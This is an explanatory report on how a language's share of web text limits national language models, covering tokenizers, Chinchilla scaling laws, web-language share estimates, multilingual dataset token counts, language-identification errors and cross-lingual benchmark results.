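# How much a language's share of web data limits the quality of a national AI model

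## What does it mean for a national model to lack text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from existing text, most of it on the web. English has nearly half of all web addresses by the count in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few. A growing number of countries still want their own language model. Whether a language's web share, meaning its percentage of the world's web pages or sites, limits how good such a model can be, as many people assume, depends a good deal on what counts as text and what counts as good.

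### Tokens and pretraining

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a sample of text by a method called byte-pair encoding. They start with single bytes, merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the sample into a new unit, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. The vocabulary therefore includes whole words from languages that are common in the sample, while words from rare languages are split into fragments.

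The number of tokens in a text depends on both its language and the tokenizer. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens that the same news text takes in different languages. French needed 31% to 58% more than English, depending on the tokenizer. Khmer needed 2.4 times as many as English with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's. A developer could therefore make the same Khmer collection look about six times bigger by using a tokenizer that splits it into smaller pieces, so token counts are comparable only when the tokenizer is the same. The extra tokens some languages need are also partly due to the tokenizer's design. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found that with a tokenizer made for Portuguese, a Portuguese text takes about a third fewer tokens than its English version.

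Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text, have it guess each next token, and adjust its parameters (often many billions of numbers) so that the right token becomes a little more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Continual pretraining is the same procedure applied to an existing model with new text, often to add a language. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less text, mainly to teach the model to follow instructions.

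A current pretraining run uses about 20 trillion tokens. The Korean company Upstage used 19.7 trillion for its Solar Open model (Upstage Solar Team, 2026, *Solar Open Technical Report*), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI used 32 and 33 trillion for its two newest models (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so 20 trillion tokens equal about 150 million novels. One percent of that is 200 billion tokens.

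The amount of text that counts as enough keeps rising, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year, so a language whose stock of text stays the same shrinks relative to them. But developers don't always aim for more text. For its next model, the Upstage Solar Team (2026), in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion better ones and trained on about 12 trillion in all.

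### Loss and the scaling law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the same measure in a form that is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Because loss is averaged per token, it can't be compared fairly between languages that a tokenizer splits differently.

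A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited text. A and B scale these two extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model or the text grows.

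Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula from more than 400 training runs, then tested it on two models. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as the older Gopher but was trained on four times as much text, using the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.

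In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and they published corrected constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following for a model with 100 billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Loss from limited text | Total predicted loss | Perplexity |
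|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 0.028 | 1.918 | 6.8 |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 1.955 | 7.1 |
| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.042 | 7.7 |
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.245 | 9.4 |

Each tenfold cut in text multiplies the text penalty by 2.3. Going from 20 trillion tokens to 2 trillion therefore raises the loss a little, and going from 200 billion to 20 billion raises it a lot. With 200 billion tokens, even a model of unlimited size would have a loss of 1.970, worse than the 100-billion-parameter model achieves with 20 trillion. If the formula holds and nothing can replace the missing tokens, developers working in a small language cannot close the gap by spending more money.

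Small differences in loss can matter a great deal on benchmarks. When Upstage's engineers redesigned a small test model, each change saved between 1% and 17% of the tokens needed to reach a given loss. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* records that the new design needed 210 billion tokens to reach a score of 0.55 on MMLU, while the old one needed 671 billion.

The exact figures are uncertain. Cutting the data from 20 trillion tokens to 200 billion raises the loss by 0.18 with the original 2022 constants, but by 0.125 with the corrected ones. The original runs used at most 500 billion tokens, mostly of English, so the figures at the top of the table are extrapolations. The losses at the bottom are probably too low. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unusually high and the formula fitted them badly. The last row,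 with 0.2 tokens per parameter, falls in that range.

The form of the scaling law has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the fitted constants barely change under three different ways of counting a model's parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how hard such laws are to estimate, still takes the 2022 fitting method as its main case. But the constants depend on how a model is trained. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A test on code cannot show whether the newer training methods also get more out of a small amount of Polish or Khmer text.

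### What makes a model national, and what makes it good

A national model is a language model built by a country's companies, universities or state, whatever languages they trained it on. It need not be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world at the time. Politicians more often talk about "sovereign AI", a term they use in various ways. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* defines it as a country's or region's capacity to control its AI systems in line with its own interests and norms. By that definition, a model that works only in English could qualify. Upstage sets a higher bar for Korea, requiring an open frontier model with strong ability in Korean. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that European governments mainly want to keep personal data at home, that much of Asia and the Middle East wants a local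 industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier cutting them off.

A country can train its model from scratch, as Switzerland did, or adapt someone else's. Câmara, who founded a company that sells an alternative, argues that most self-described national models are foreign ones with a comparatively small amount of local training on top, and that they inherit their vocabulary and most of their knowledge from the original. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 even requires anyone who distributes a model derived from it to begin that model's name with "Llama". But when a country lacks text, this inheritance is an advantage, because the original model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of other people's text.

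"Good" covers at least three things, and a Polish model could do well at one of them and badly at another.

- General ability is skill at tasks such as mathematics, coding and academic subjects that depend little on the language used. A test question: one pipe fills a tank in six hours and another fills it in three, so how long do both take together? The answer is two hours in any language.
- Ability in the language is the skill of understanding and writing it properly. Is "five cats" *pięć koty* or *pięć kotów*? It is *kotów*, because Polish nouns change their ending after five.
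- Local knowledge is knowledge of the country's people, places, law, history and customs. By what date must an employee in Poland normally file the annual tax return, form PIT-37? By 30 April.

A model could explain the pipes correctly but use the wrong noun endings, or write fluent Polish but give the wrong tax deadline. Benchmarks often mix general ability, fluency and local knowledge. MMLU is supposed to test general ability, yet one of its 57 subjects is US foreign policy, so a Polish translation partly tests local knowledge about the US rather than Poland. Upstage treated local knowledge separately in at least one respect, by saving a special block of Korean cultural material for the last phase of Solar Open's pretraining.

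### From web share to a weak model

The case that a small language makes for a weak national model is a chain of four links:

1. The language has a small share of the web.
2. Developers therefore have few tokens of it.
3. A model that learns from so few tokens is therefore weak in the language.
4. The country's national model is therefore weak.

A small share of web data does not necessarily mean that a language lacks text. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. One percent of even 100 trillion words is a trillion, and a developer who discarded 90% of that as junk would still have 100 billion. If the English web doubled in size, the Polish share would fall even though the amount of Polish text stayed the same. Shares also count pages or sites, which vary in length, and leave out text in libraries and archives.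 Korean accounts for 0.8% of indexed web content, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, yet general Korean text made up 5.6% of Solar Open's training tokens.

Having few tokens in a language need not mean a weak model in that language, because text in other languages may help. Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on another. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic from English probably does not have to relearn it from Polish. This help can be expressed as effective data, the amount of fresh text in the target language that would have done as much good as the foreign or repeated text that developers used. If effective data replaces D in the scaling law, the shortage may be much smaller than the raw token count suggests. Other languages can also do harm, which researchers call interference. A model of fixed size tends to get worse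 at each language as developers add more of them, a loss known as the curse of multilinguality.

Developers can also add synthetic text, which a model has written or rewritten, to natural text, which people wrote in the language themselves. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Solar Open, and synthetic text makes up 60% of the main training mixture for Solar Open 2. A model could write endless correct Polish sentences about cats, but it probably couldn't supply a tax deadline it never learned unless somebody gave it documents to work from.

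Finally, a national model may learn mostly from English. More than 80% of that Solar Open 2 mixture is English, though the model is a Korean national model. If the aim is general ability, a shortage of Korean text may then hardly matter. Relying on English works much less well for local knowledge, because a model can't learn from English text what no one has written in English.

### Who thinks text is the limit

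Several institutions largely assume that a shortage of text in a language leads to weaker models. The World Bank economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes that models will be less powerful and less useful in languages that lack the data. The Institute of Central Europe in Lublin (IES, 2026) makes the same case for smaller European languages, in which it finds that global models handle inflection poorly, lose coherence and fabricate facts more often. The Upstage Solar Team holds that most languages other than English and Chinese have too little training text, and in 2026 people were arguing over whether even Chinese has enough. European governments are spending heavily on text collections and other resources for their languages, although Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, sees geopolitics as a considerable motive for the spending.

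The doubters mostly point to shortages of things other than text. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that building such a model takes billions of dollars, scarce chips and much engineering talent, and that for most countries the attempt risks being expensive and futile. Gordon accepts that Korean, Cantonese and Indonesian lack the large collections of text that English and Mandarin have, but also lists processors, data centers and salaries among the obstacles. One of his interviewees, Pak-Sun Ting, doubts that so much is needed. Ting's Hong Kong company, Votee AI, trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, and he says that governments do not need the most powerful models.

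The two sides are addressing somewhat different questions. Mahler and IES describe how the big global models perform in smaller languages. This is relevant to whether having few tokens leads to weak ability in a language, but much less relevant to what a Polish developer could achieve by building a Polish model. The columnist shows that money and chips are scarce, but a country can be short of text as well.

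## How much text does each language have on the web?

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese range from 1.3% to 19%. The organisations that produce them count different things on different samples of the web. A developer can't use any of these percentages directly, because a model trains on tokens, and converting a share of pages into a number of tokens takes several steps.

### Shares of sites and shares of pages

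The most quoted figures come from W3Techs, a service that surveys which technologies and languages websites use. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives monthly shares, the latest for 15 August 2026. These add up to almost exactly 100%, so W3Techs in effect credits each site to one language. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI) considers this a serious mistake, since many sites come in several languages. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) gives two alternative sets of figures, one that OBDILCI measured on the million most visited sites and one that it estimated for the whole web with a model.

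| Language | % of websites (W3Techs) | % of pages, most visited sites (OBDILCI) | % of pages, whole web (OBDILCI model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Spanish | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| German | 5.9 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Japanese | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| French | 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Polish | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 1.3 | 2.8 | 19.0 |
| Korean | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Arabic | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
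| Hindi | under 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Swahili | under 0.1 | not listed | not listed |

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that maintains a public archive of web pages, measures each language's share by counting pages. A program called CLD2 examines each HTML page, and the statistics record only the first language it returns (Common Crawl, 2024). By this count, Chinese has been near 5%. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) ran nearly 100 of Common Crawl's crawls through another detector, which classified about 40% of the documents as English. Some languages with many speakers have very small shares. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers but accounts for only 0.0127% of pages in the August 2026 crawl, and Amharic accounts for 0.0046%, according to Keenable's automatically generated tabulation, *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*.

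The estimates differ partly because W3Techs counts websites, so that a site with ten pages counts as much as one with a million, while Common Crawl counts pages. But this can't be the main reason for the gap in the figures for Chinese. The crawling company Dataprovider also counts websites, and it found in *What languages does the web speak?* that roughly 10% of them are in Chinese.

The choice of sites probably matters more. W3Techs surveys popular sites, and OBDILCI also found less than 3% Chinese when it ran its own measurement on Tranco, a ranking of popular sites. *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (OBDILCI, 2026) attributes this low share to the companies whose data feed the ranking, because they mostly track sites from Western countries. OBDILCI suspects that the Chinese sites on the list are the ones that Chinese speakers abroad visit. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been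 biased towards English.

The site counts are also unstable. In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), German fell from 6.0% of websites in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and was back at 5.6% by 2025, while English rose from 54.0% to 63.6% and then fell to 49.3%. A change in the sample or method is a likelier explanation than a real loss and recovery of German websites.

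### Is English half of the web or a fifth?

OBDILCI calls it disinformation to put English's share of the web at 50%. Its program looks for every language version of a site and finds an average of three per site among the million most visited. OBDILCI proposes correcting W3Techs' figure by dividing it by that average, and it regards the correction as confirmed because it calculates that 56% divided by 3 is about 22%. The correct result is less than 19%, and W3Techs' current figure would give 16.5%.

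The division gives too low a figure because it counts English only where it is a site's main language, which leaves out the English pages of a German manufacturer, for example. If OBDILCI's percentages count language versions, then English's 21.8% share, at three versions per site, means that about 65% of these sites have an English version. The two organisations can then both be right, with about half of popular sites mainly in English, about two thirds offering some English, and English making up about a fifth of all versions. A developer can't learn much from these numbers about how much text is available, since a site's second language may amount to five translated pages.

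OBDILCI's figures for the whole web are estimates rather than measurements. OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) explains that a language with more speakers online tends to have more pages, so OBDILCI starts from the number of connected speakers and adjusts for factors such as internet traffic and the languages that software supports. It gives a confidence interval of plus or minus 20%.

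This approach avoids the Western bias of popularity rankings, and it is a reason to distrust the 1.3% for Chinese. But it may overestimate languages whose speakers read and write online mostly in another language. In the model, Hindi has a larger share of the web than French. Yet when Penedo and colleagues compared four older multilingual collections, only two had enough Hindi for a training run of 30 billion tokens without heavy repetition. Their own collection has 292 billion tokens of French. Perhaps crawlers don't reach the missing Hindi, but in that case developers can't train on it.

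### From shares to tokens

Several groups have turned web archives into cleaned collections that anyone can download. Google released MADLAD-400 in 2023. The company Hugging Face made FineWeb for English and FineWeb2, the work of Penedo and colleagues, for other languages. The largest collection is HPLT 3.0, from a European academic consortium, with about 30 trillion tokens. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens in all of these collections with the same tokenizer, Gemma 3's. The table gives their counts in billions of tokens beside W3Techs' shares.

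| Language | % of websites | HPLT 3.0 | FineWeb and FineWeb2 | MADLAD-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5 | 16,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| Spanish | 6.0 | 658 | 329 | 254 |
| French | 4.5 | 584 | 292 | 269 |
| Czech | 0.9 | 126 | 67 | 50 |
| Ukrainian | 0.7 | 81 | 49 | 31 |
| Finnish | 0.4 | 73 | 48 | 34 |
| Norwegian | 0.3 | 52 | 53 | 22 |
| Basque | not listed | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For these European languages, web share is a decent guide to the amount of text. Each percentage point of websites corresponds to between 110 and 180 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0, from Spanish to Finnish. English gets over 320 billion per point, but part of that is repetition. To save computation, HPLT removed near-duplicates in English, Russian and Chinese only within each crawl, not across the whole collection as it did for other languages. A page in one of those three languages that stayed online for years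 can therefore appear many times.

The amount of text found for a language also depends on how much raw web data is searched. HPLT used 7.2 petabytes of raw archives, including old crawls from the Internet Archive. It ended up with about twice as much Spanish, French, Czech and Basque text as FineWeb2, but the extra archives added no Norwegian text.

For these amounts of text, the corrected scaling law from the previous section gives a text penalty of 0.10 for a model trained only on HPLT's French, 0.18 for Czech and 0.70 for Basque, compared with 0.028 for 20 trillion tokens. These values are rough, but the penalty is clearly much larger for Basque than for French.

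### A worked example

Suppose that a language has 1% of Common Crawl's pages. How many usable tokens does a monthly crawl add?

1. The February 2026 crawl had 2.1 billion pages, according to Common Crawl (2026). One percent is 21 million pages. At about 1,000 tokens per page, which is the average for Czech in FineWeb2, that would be 21 billion tokens.
2. Only 626 million of the addresses, or 30%, were new. The rest were repeat visits. If the language is typical, 6.3 million of its pages are new.
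3. FineWeb2's pipeline has three groups of quality filters. Applied separately, they remove on average 40%, 47% and 26% of the text. If they act independently, 24% survives. If they all catch the same bad pages, 53% does. That leaves between 1.5 and 3.3 million pages.
4. At 1,000 tokens each, the crawl adds 1.5 to 3.3 billion tokens.

Czech, with 0.9% of websites, provides a check on this estimate. FineWeb2 contains 67 billion Czech tokens from 96 crawls, or 0.7 billion per crawl. The estimate is therefore two to five times too high, probably because much of the text at new addresses duplicates text at old ones. Roughly 3% of the 21 billion raw tokens end up as new, usable text.

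Even the documents that remain vary in quality. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers read samples of HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages. In Japanese, around half of the documents contained unwanted text such as menu items or cut-off sentences, while in German hardly any did. These judgments are rough, since one reader of Czech marked 34% of the documents as unnatural and another marked 1%.

### Mislabelled text

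Before anyone can count or filter text by language, a program has to identify the language. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested how well such programs work on real web pages in *CommonLID* (2026). Native speakers labelled lines from web crawls, which gave a test set of 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The researchers ran eight programs on it and scored them with F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the text in a language and rarely labels other text as that language.

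GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on CommonLID. OpenLID-v2, which HPLT uses, fell from 90.4 to 68.0, and CLD2, which Common Crawl uses, fell from 87.8 to 79.3. Each score covers only the languages that the program supports, and the two test sets contain different languages, so some of the drop may come from harder languages rather than messier text. On the other hand, the researchers used existing identifiers to find pages for the speakers to label, so CommonLID mostly leaves out text that those programs fail to recognise, and their scores on it are probably too high.

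Small languages suffer most, for a reason that has more to do with arithmetic than with linguistics. Penedo and colleagues give the formula for precision, the fraction of text carrying a language's label that is really in that language:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here x is the language's true share of the crawl, r is the fraction of its text that the program finds, and f is the fraction of all other text that the program wrongly labels as that language. Suppose r is 95% and f is 0.1%, which is GlotLID's average error rate on 76 widely supported languages. The collection for a language with 5% of the crawl is then 98% correct, but for a language with 0.01% it is only 9% correct, because the mislabeled text far exceeds the text actually in that language.

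Penedo and colleagues' pipeline produced two terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers, but most of it was English and German. The filter meant to catch such errors looked for common Dagbani words, but the team had taken its word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contains many untranslated English articles. Filtering with a cleaned list removed more than 99% of the text. Native speakers also found that only 1.75% of the documents labeled as Moroccan Arabic were labeled correctly, and further filtering raised this to only about 4%.

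Language identifiers also confuse some languages with their bigger relatives. HPLT's identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it labeled most of those pages as Bosnian. Readers found that around 70% of the "Bosnian" sample was in another language. Such errors were rare in Chinese, German and Hindi. A government planning a Korean or Polish model can mostly ignore the problem. One planning a model for a smaller language or a spoken variety should have people read samples before relying on any token count.

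### Filters made for English

Quality filters are simple rules that discard a page if its words are unusually long or short, if too few lines end in punctuation, or if it repeats itself. Developers mostly set the limits using English text, and normal text in another language can fall outside them. German words are longer than English ones, and Chinese words are shorter. Thai doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would count a long Thai article as a few enormous words and discard it as too short.

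Penedo and colleagues tried the filter limits FineWeb uses for English on nine other languages. In two of the three groups of filters, the limits were unusable for at least one language, because a single filter removed either more than 75% of the data or none of it. The team therefore set the limits separately for each language, using statistics from its Wikipedia or from the crawl, and trained small models to check the results. Models trained on the resulting dataset, FineWeb2, beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages.

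In some languages, however, a collection that specialists had built for that language alone did better still. This is encouraging for national developers, because general-purpose pipelines discard or fail to clean some of the text that a language seems to lack, and people who know the language can recover part of it.

### The byte premium

Many dataset descriptions give size in gigabytes, which overstates the amount of text in some scripts relative to others. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Hindi or Chinese character takes three. The extra bytes a language needs for the same content are its byte premium.

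The GDELT Project, which analyses news media, counted 643 million characters and 1.16 billion bytes in two years of transcripts from the television channel Russia 1, or 1.8 bytes per character. Plain English uses one byte per character, so a terabyte of Russian has only a little over half as many characters as a terabyte of English. Chinese also uses more bytes per character, but largely offsets this by needing far fewer characters to express the same thing. Hindi doesn't, so a comparison in gigabytes understates the shortage of Hindi text.

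Counting tokens with one tokenizer, as Oepen and colleagues did, avoids this problem but creates a similar one. The tokenizer splits Khmer into smaller pieces than English, so a billion tokens of Khmer hold much less content than a billion tokens of English.

### What crawlers miss

Web crawls capture only part of what people write. Common Crawl doesn't crawl where site owners ask it not to, and it limits its visits to avoid overloading servers, which leaves the biggest sites underrepresented. Until March 2025 it cut files off at one mebibyte (about a million bytes), and the limit is now five. It can't read posts behind a login, and in China much public writing is in closed apps such as WeChat and Douyin. Since December 2024 it has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses to crawl, according to its project page.

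Books, newspapers in library archives and recorded broadcasts are mostly missing too. Broadcasts would add little for a large language. The two years of Russia 1 contained 97.9 million words, while hundreds of billions of tokens are available in French or Spanish. But forty years of broadcasts at that rate would contain about two billion words. For Basque, that would be comparable to all the text in HPLT 3.0, provided that someone had kept the recordings and could transcribe them accurately.

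The web also covers different subjects in different languages. FineWeb2 has text for 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, or about ten million tokens. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues found the same pattern in HPLT 3.0, especially for African languages. In the larger European languages, text written to sell something is at least as common as news and other narrative.

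A token count doesn't show what the text is about. Ten million tokens of scripture may teach a model a good deal of grammar and religious vocabulary, but they contain nothing about how to register a company in Accra.

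## Do models do worse in languages with less web text?

Models do worse in languages with less web text, but how much worse depends on the model and the test. The best current models answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Translating into a language with very little text and back again is much harder, and models lose a lot of the meaning.

### Exam questions

Developers usually translate an English exam and give a model the same questions in each language. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, with ten answer options per question instead of four, and reports results for 36 models in 29 languages.

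The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its English score, next to the W3Techs website shares from the previous section. The scores for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are from MMLU-ProX, and those for the two Claude models are from Global-MMLU.

| Language | % of websites | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
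| Spanish | 6.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| German | 5.9 | 91.0 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Chinese | 1.3 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Korean | 0.9 | 83.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Arabic | 0.6 | 77.6 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | under 0.1 | 84.3 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Swahili | under 0.1 | 74.6 | 87.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | no figure | 48.1 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 98.5 |

Llama's scores fall fairly steadily as a language's web share falls. Qwen's scores stay close to its English score for languages with at least Hindi's web share, then drop sharply below that. Fable 5.2's scores barely fall. The gap between English and Arabic on MMLU-ProX is 14.7 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B, 7.8 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 6.9 for Qwen3-32B, but only 2.0 for the larger Qwen model in the table.

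Several languages don't fit the pattern. German has over five times as many pages in Common Crawl as Indonesian, by the count used in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), but Llama scored lower in German (59.8%) than in Indonesian (65.5%). Llama also scored slightly higher in Nepali than in Arabic, which has twelve times as many pages.

Some of the score differences between languages are noise. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 68.1% in Marathi but only 59.9% in English, which can't reflect a real difference in its knowledge. A small Chinese model, InternLM3-8B, scored 28.9% in Serbian and 0.0% in Czech, although guessing among ten options should give about 10%. The scoring program probably couldn't read its Czech answers. A difference of a few points between two languages therefore means little for any one model.

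The Claude percentages may also understate the gap that users notice. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English, a Yoruba score at 98.5% of that level means about 11 errors instead of 10. At Haiku's 87.0%, the errors more than double, to about 22. Anthropic also ran its models at the highest reasoning effort, and the gap may be wider at lower settings.

### Bigger and newer models

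The results on MMLU-ProX suggest that making a model more capable helps most in the languages where it is weakest. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 12.6 points higher than the one with 4 billion in English and 20.5 points higher in Wolof, a language of Senegal. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did no better in English than the related DeepSeek-V3, but it scored 11.3 points higher in Wolof and 9.3 points higher in Yoruba.

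*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that extra capacity amplifies the benefit of plentiful text but doesn't make up for a lack of it. But its questions were about the structure of languages. A model that understands a physics question in Wolof can answer it with physics it learned from English, but it can't work out the rules of Wolof grammar that way.

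The gap has narrowed quickly over model generations. In an older version of Anthropic's table, Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 46.1% of its English score in Yoruba and 64.7% in Swahili, compared with 87.0% and 94.0% for Haiku 5.5 in the newer version. The larger Opus model rose from 78.9% to 96.3% in Yoruba between versions 4 and 5.5. The older table used a different translation of MMLU, so part of the change could come from the test. But Yoruba scores also rose within the older table, which used the same translations throughout, from 64.9% of the English score for Sonnet 3.5 to 76.7% for Sonnet 3.7.

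### Translation and grammar

Exam scores mostly measure general ability. Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS tried to measure ability in the language itself. In their test, a model translates an English sentence into a language such as Fijian and then, in a separate request, translates its own Fijian back into English. Three other models compare the result with the original and grade how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 300 translations, the average of the models' grades correlated at 0.78 with the average of grades from three professional linguists.

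The researchers tested 53 models on the same English sentences, translated into 29 languages, and compared each language's average score with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. The correlation was 0.86, so a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages. Because the scale is logarithmic, the average score falls about as much between 1% of pages and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 0.01%.

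German, with 6% of pages, scored 0.88. Fijian, with 0.0001%, scored 0.29, close to the grade for a translation with a substantial part of its meaning missing or wrong. Between the two, the score falls by about 0.12 points for each tenfold drop in share. The trend flattens among languages with the largest shares, where Portuguese scored 0.89 with less than half of German's share.

Maltese is the clearest exception. It has only 0.003% of pages but scored 0.74, well above the 0.47 or so that a line from German to Fijian would give it. Burkert and colleagues point out that Maltese is an official language of the European Union, with carefully translated texts and sustained institutional support. A model trained on good parallel texts in Maltese and English could learn to translate between the two languages without much Maltese web text.

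Here too, newer models do better. Across the release dates in the sample, the average for the ten languages with the least text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the large languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the small languages. The gap between small and large languages is still much wider than in Anthropic's exam scores, where the two are nearly equal.

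One likely reason for the difference is that an exam only requires a model to understand the question and pick an option, while a translation requires it to write. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found the same difference in tests on 14 African languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was notably harder for the models, especially from English or French into African languages.

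Embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meanings, also tend to score higher in languages with more web text. *ALEE* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.73 between their scores on two tests and the amount of text in each language in CC-100, an older web collection.

Burkert and colleagues also tested grammar by asking models whether a sentence contained an error. Linguists wrote 100 difficult sentences per language and kept only those that at least two of five models had misjudged. For example, the Finnish for "to Thailand" is *Thaimaahan*, but three of the five models accepted the incorrect *Thaimaaseen*. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 on these sentences. The same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on more ordinary errors.

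These grammar scores can't rank languages, because the test sentences differ for each language. Nearly all models failed the Polish set and most did better than chance on the Kinyarwanda set, although Polish has several hundred times as many web pages. The Polish sentences may have been harder. Still, Polish makes up 2% of Common Crawl, and that was evidently not enough for these models to learn the finer points of its grammar.

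### Errors in the tests

A low score in a language can also come from a bad translation of the question. Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) investigated this in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* using MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. They had noticed that models did badly in French, even though it has plenty of text. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French.

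They found two main causes. Some translations had changed the problem. One English question gave a discount on "every second glass", but the German version gave it on every additional glass. The scoring program also misread numbers. In French, two thousand is written as 2.000, which the program read as a decimal, and it didn't recognise Bengali digits.

After the team corrected the questions and the scoring, GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. Gemma-3-27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. For the strongest models, the differences between languages almost disappeared.

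The correction may have gone slightly too far. The team looked for faulty questions among those that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, it repeated the process or reworded the English original. This could have made some questions easier that were translated correctly but were harder in Telugu. Scores near 100% also leave little room for differences between languages. Smaller models still had gaps on the corrected test. Gemma-3-12B scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% and 81.2%.

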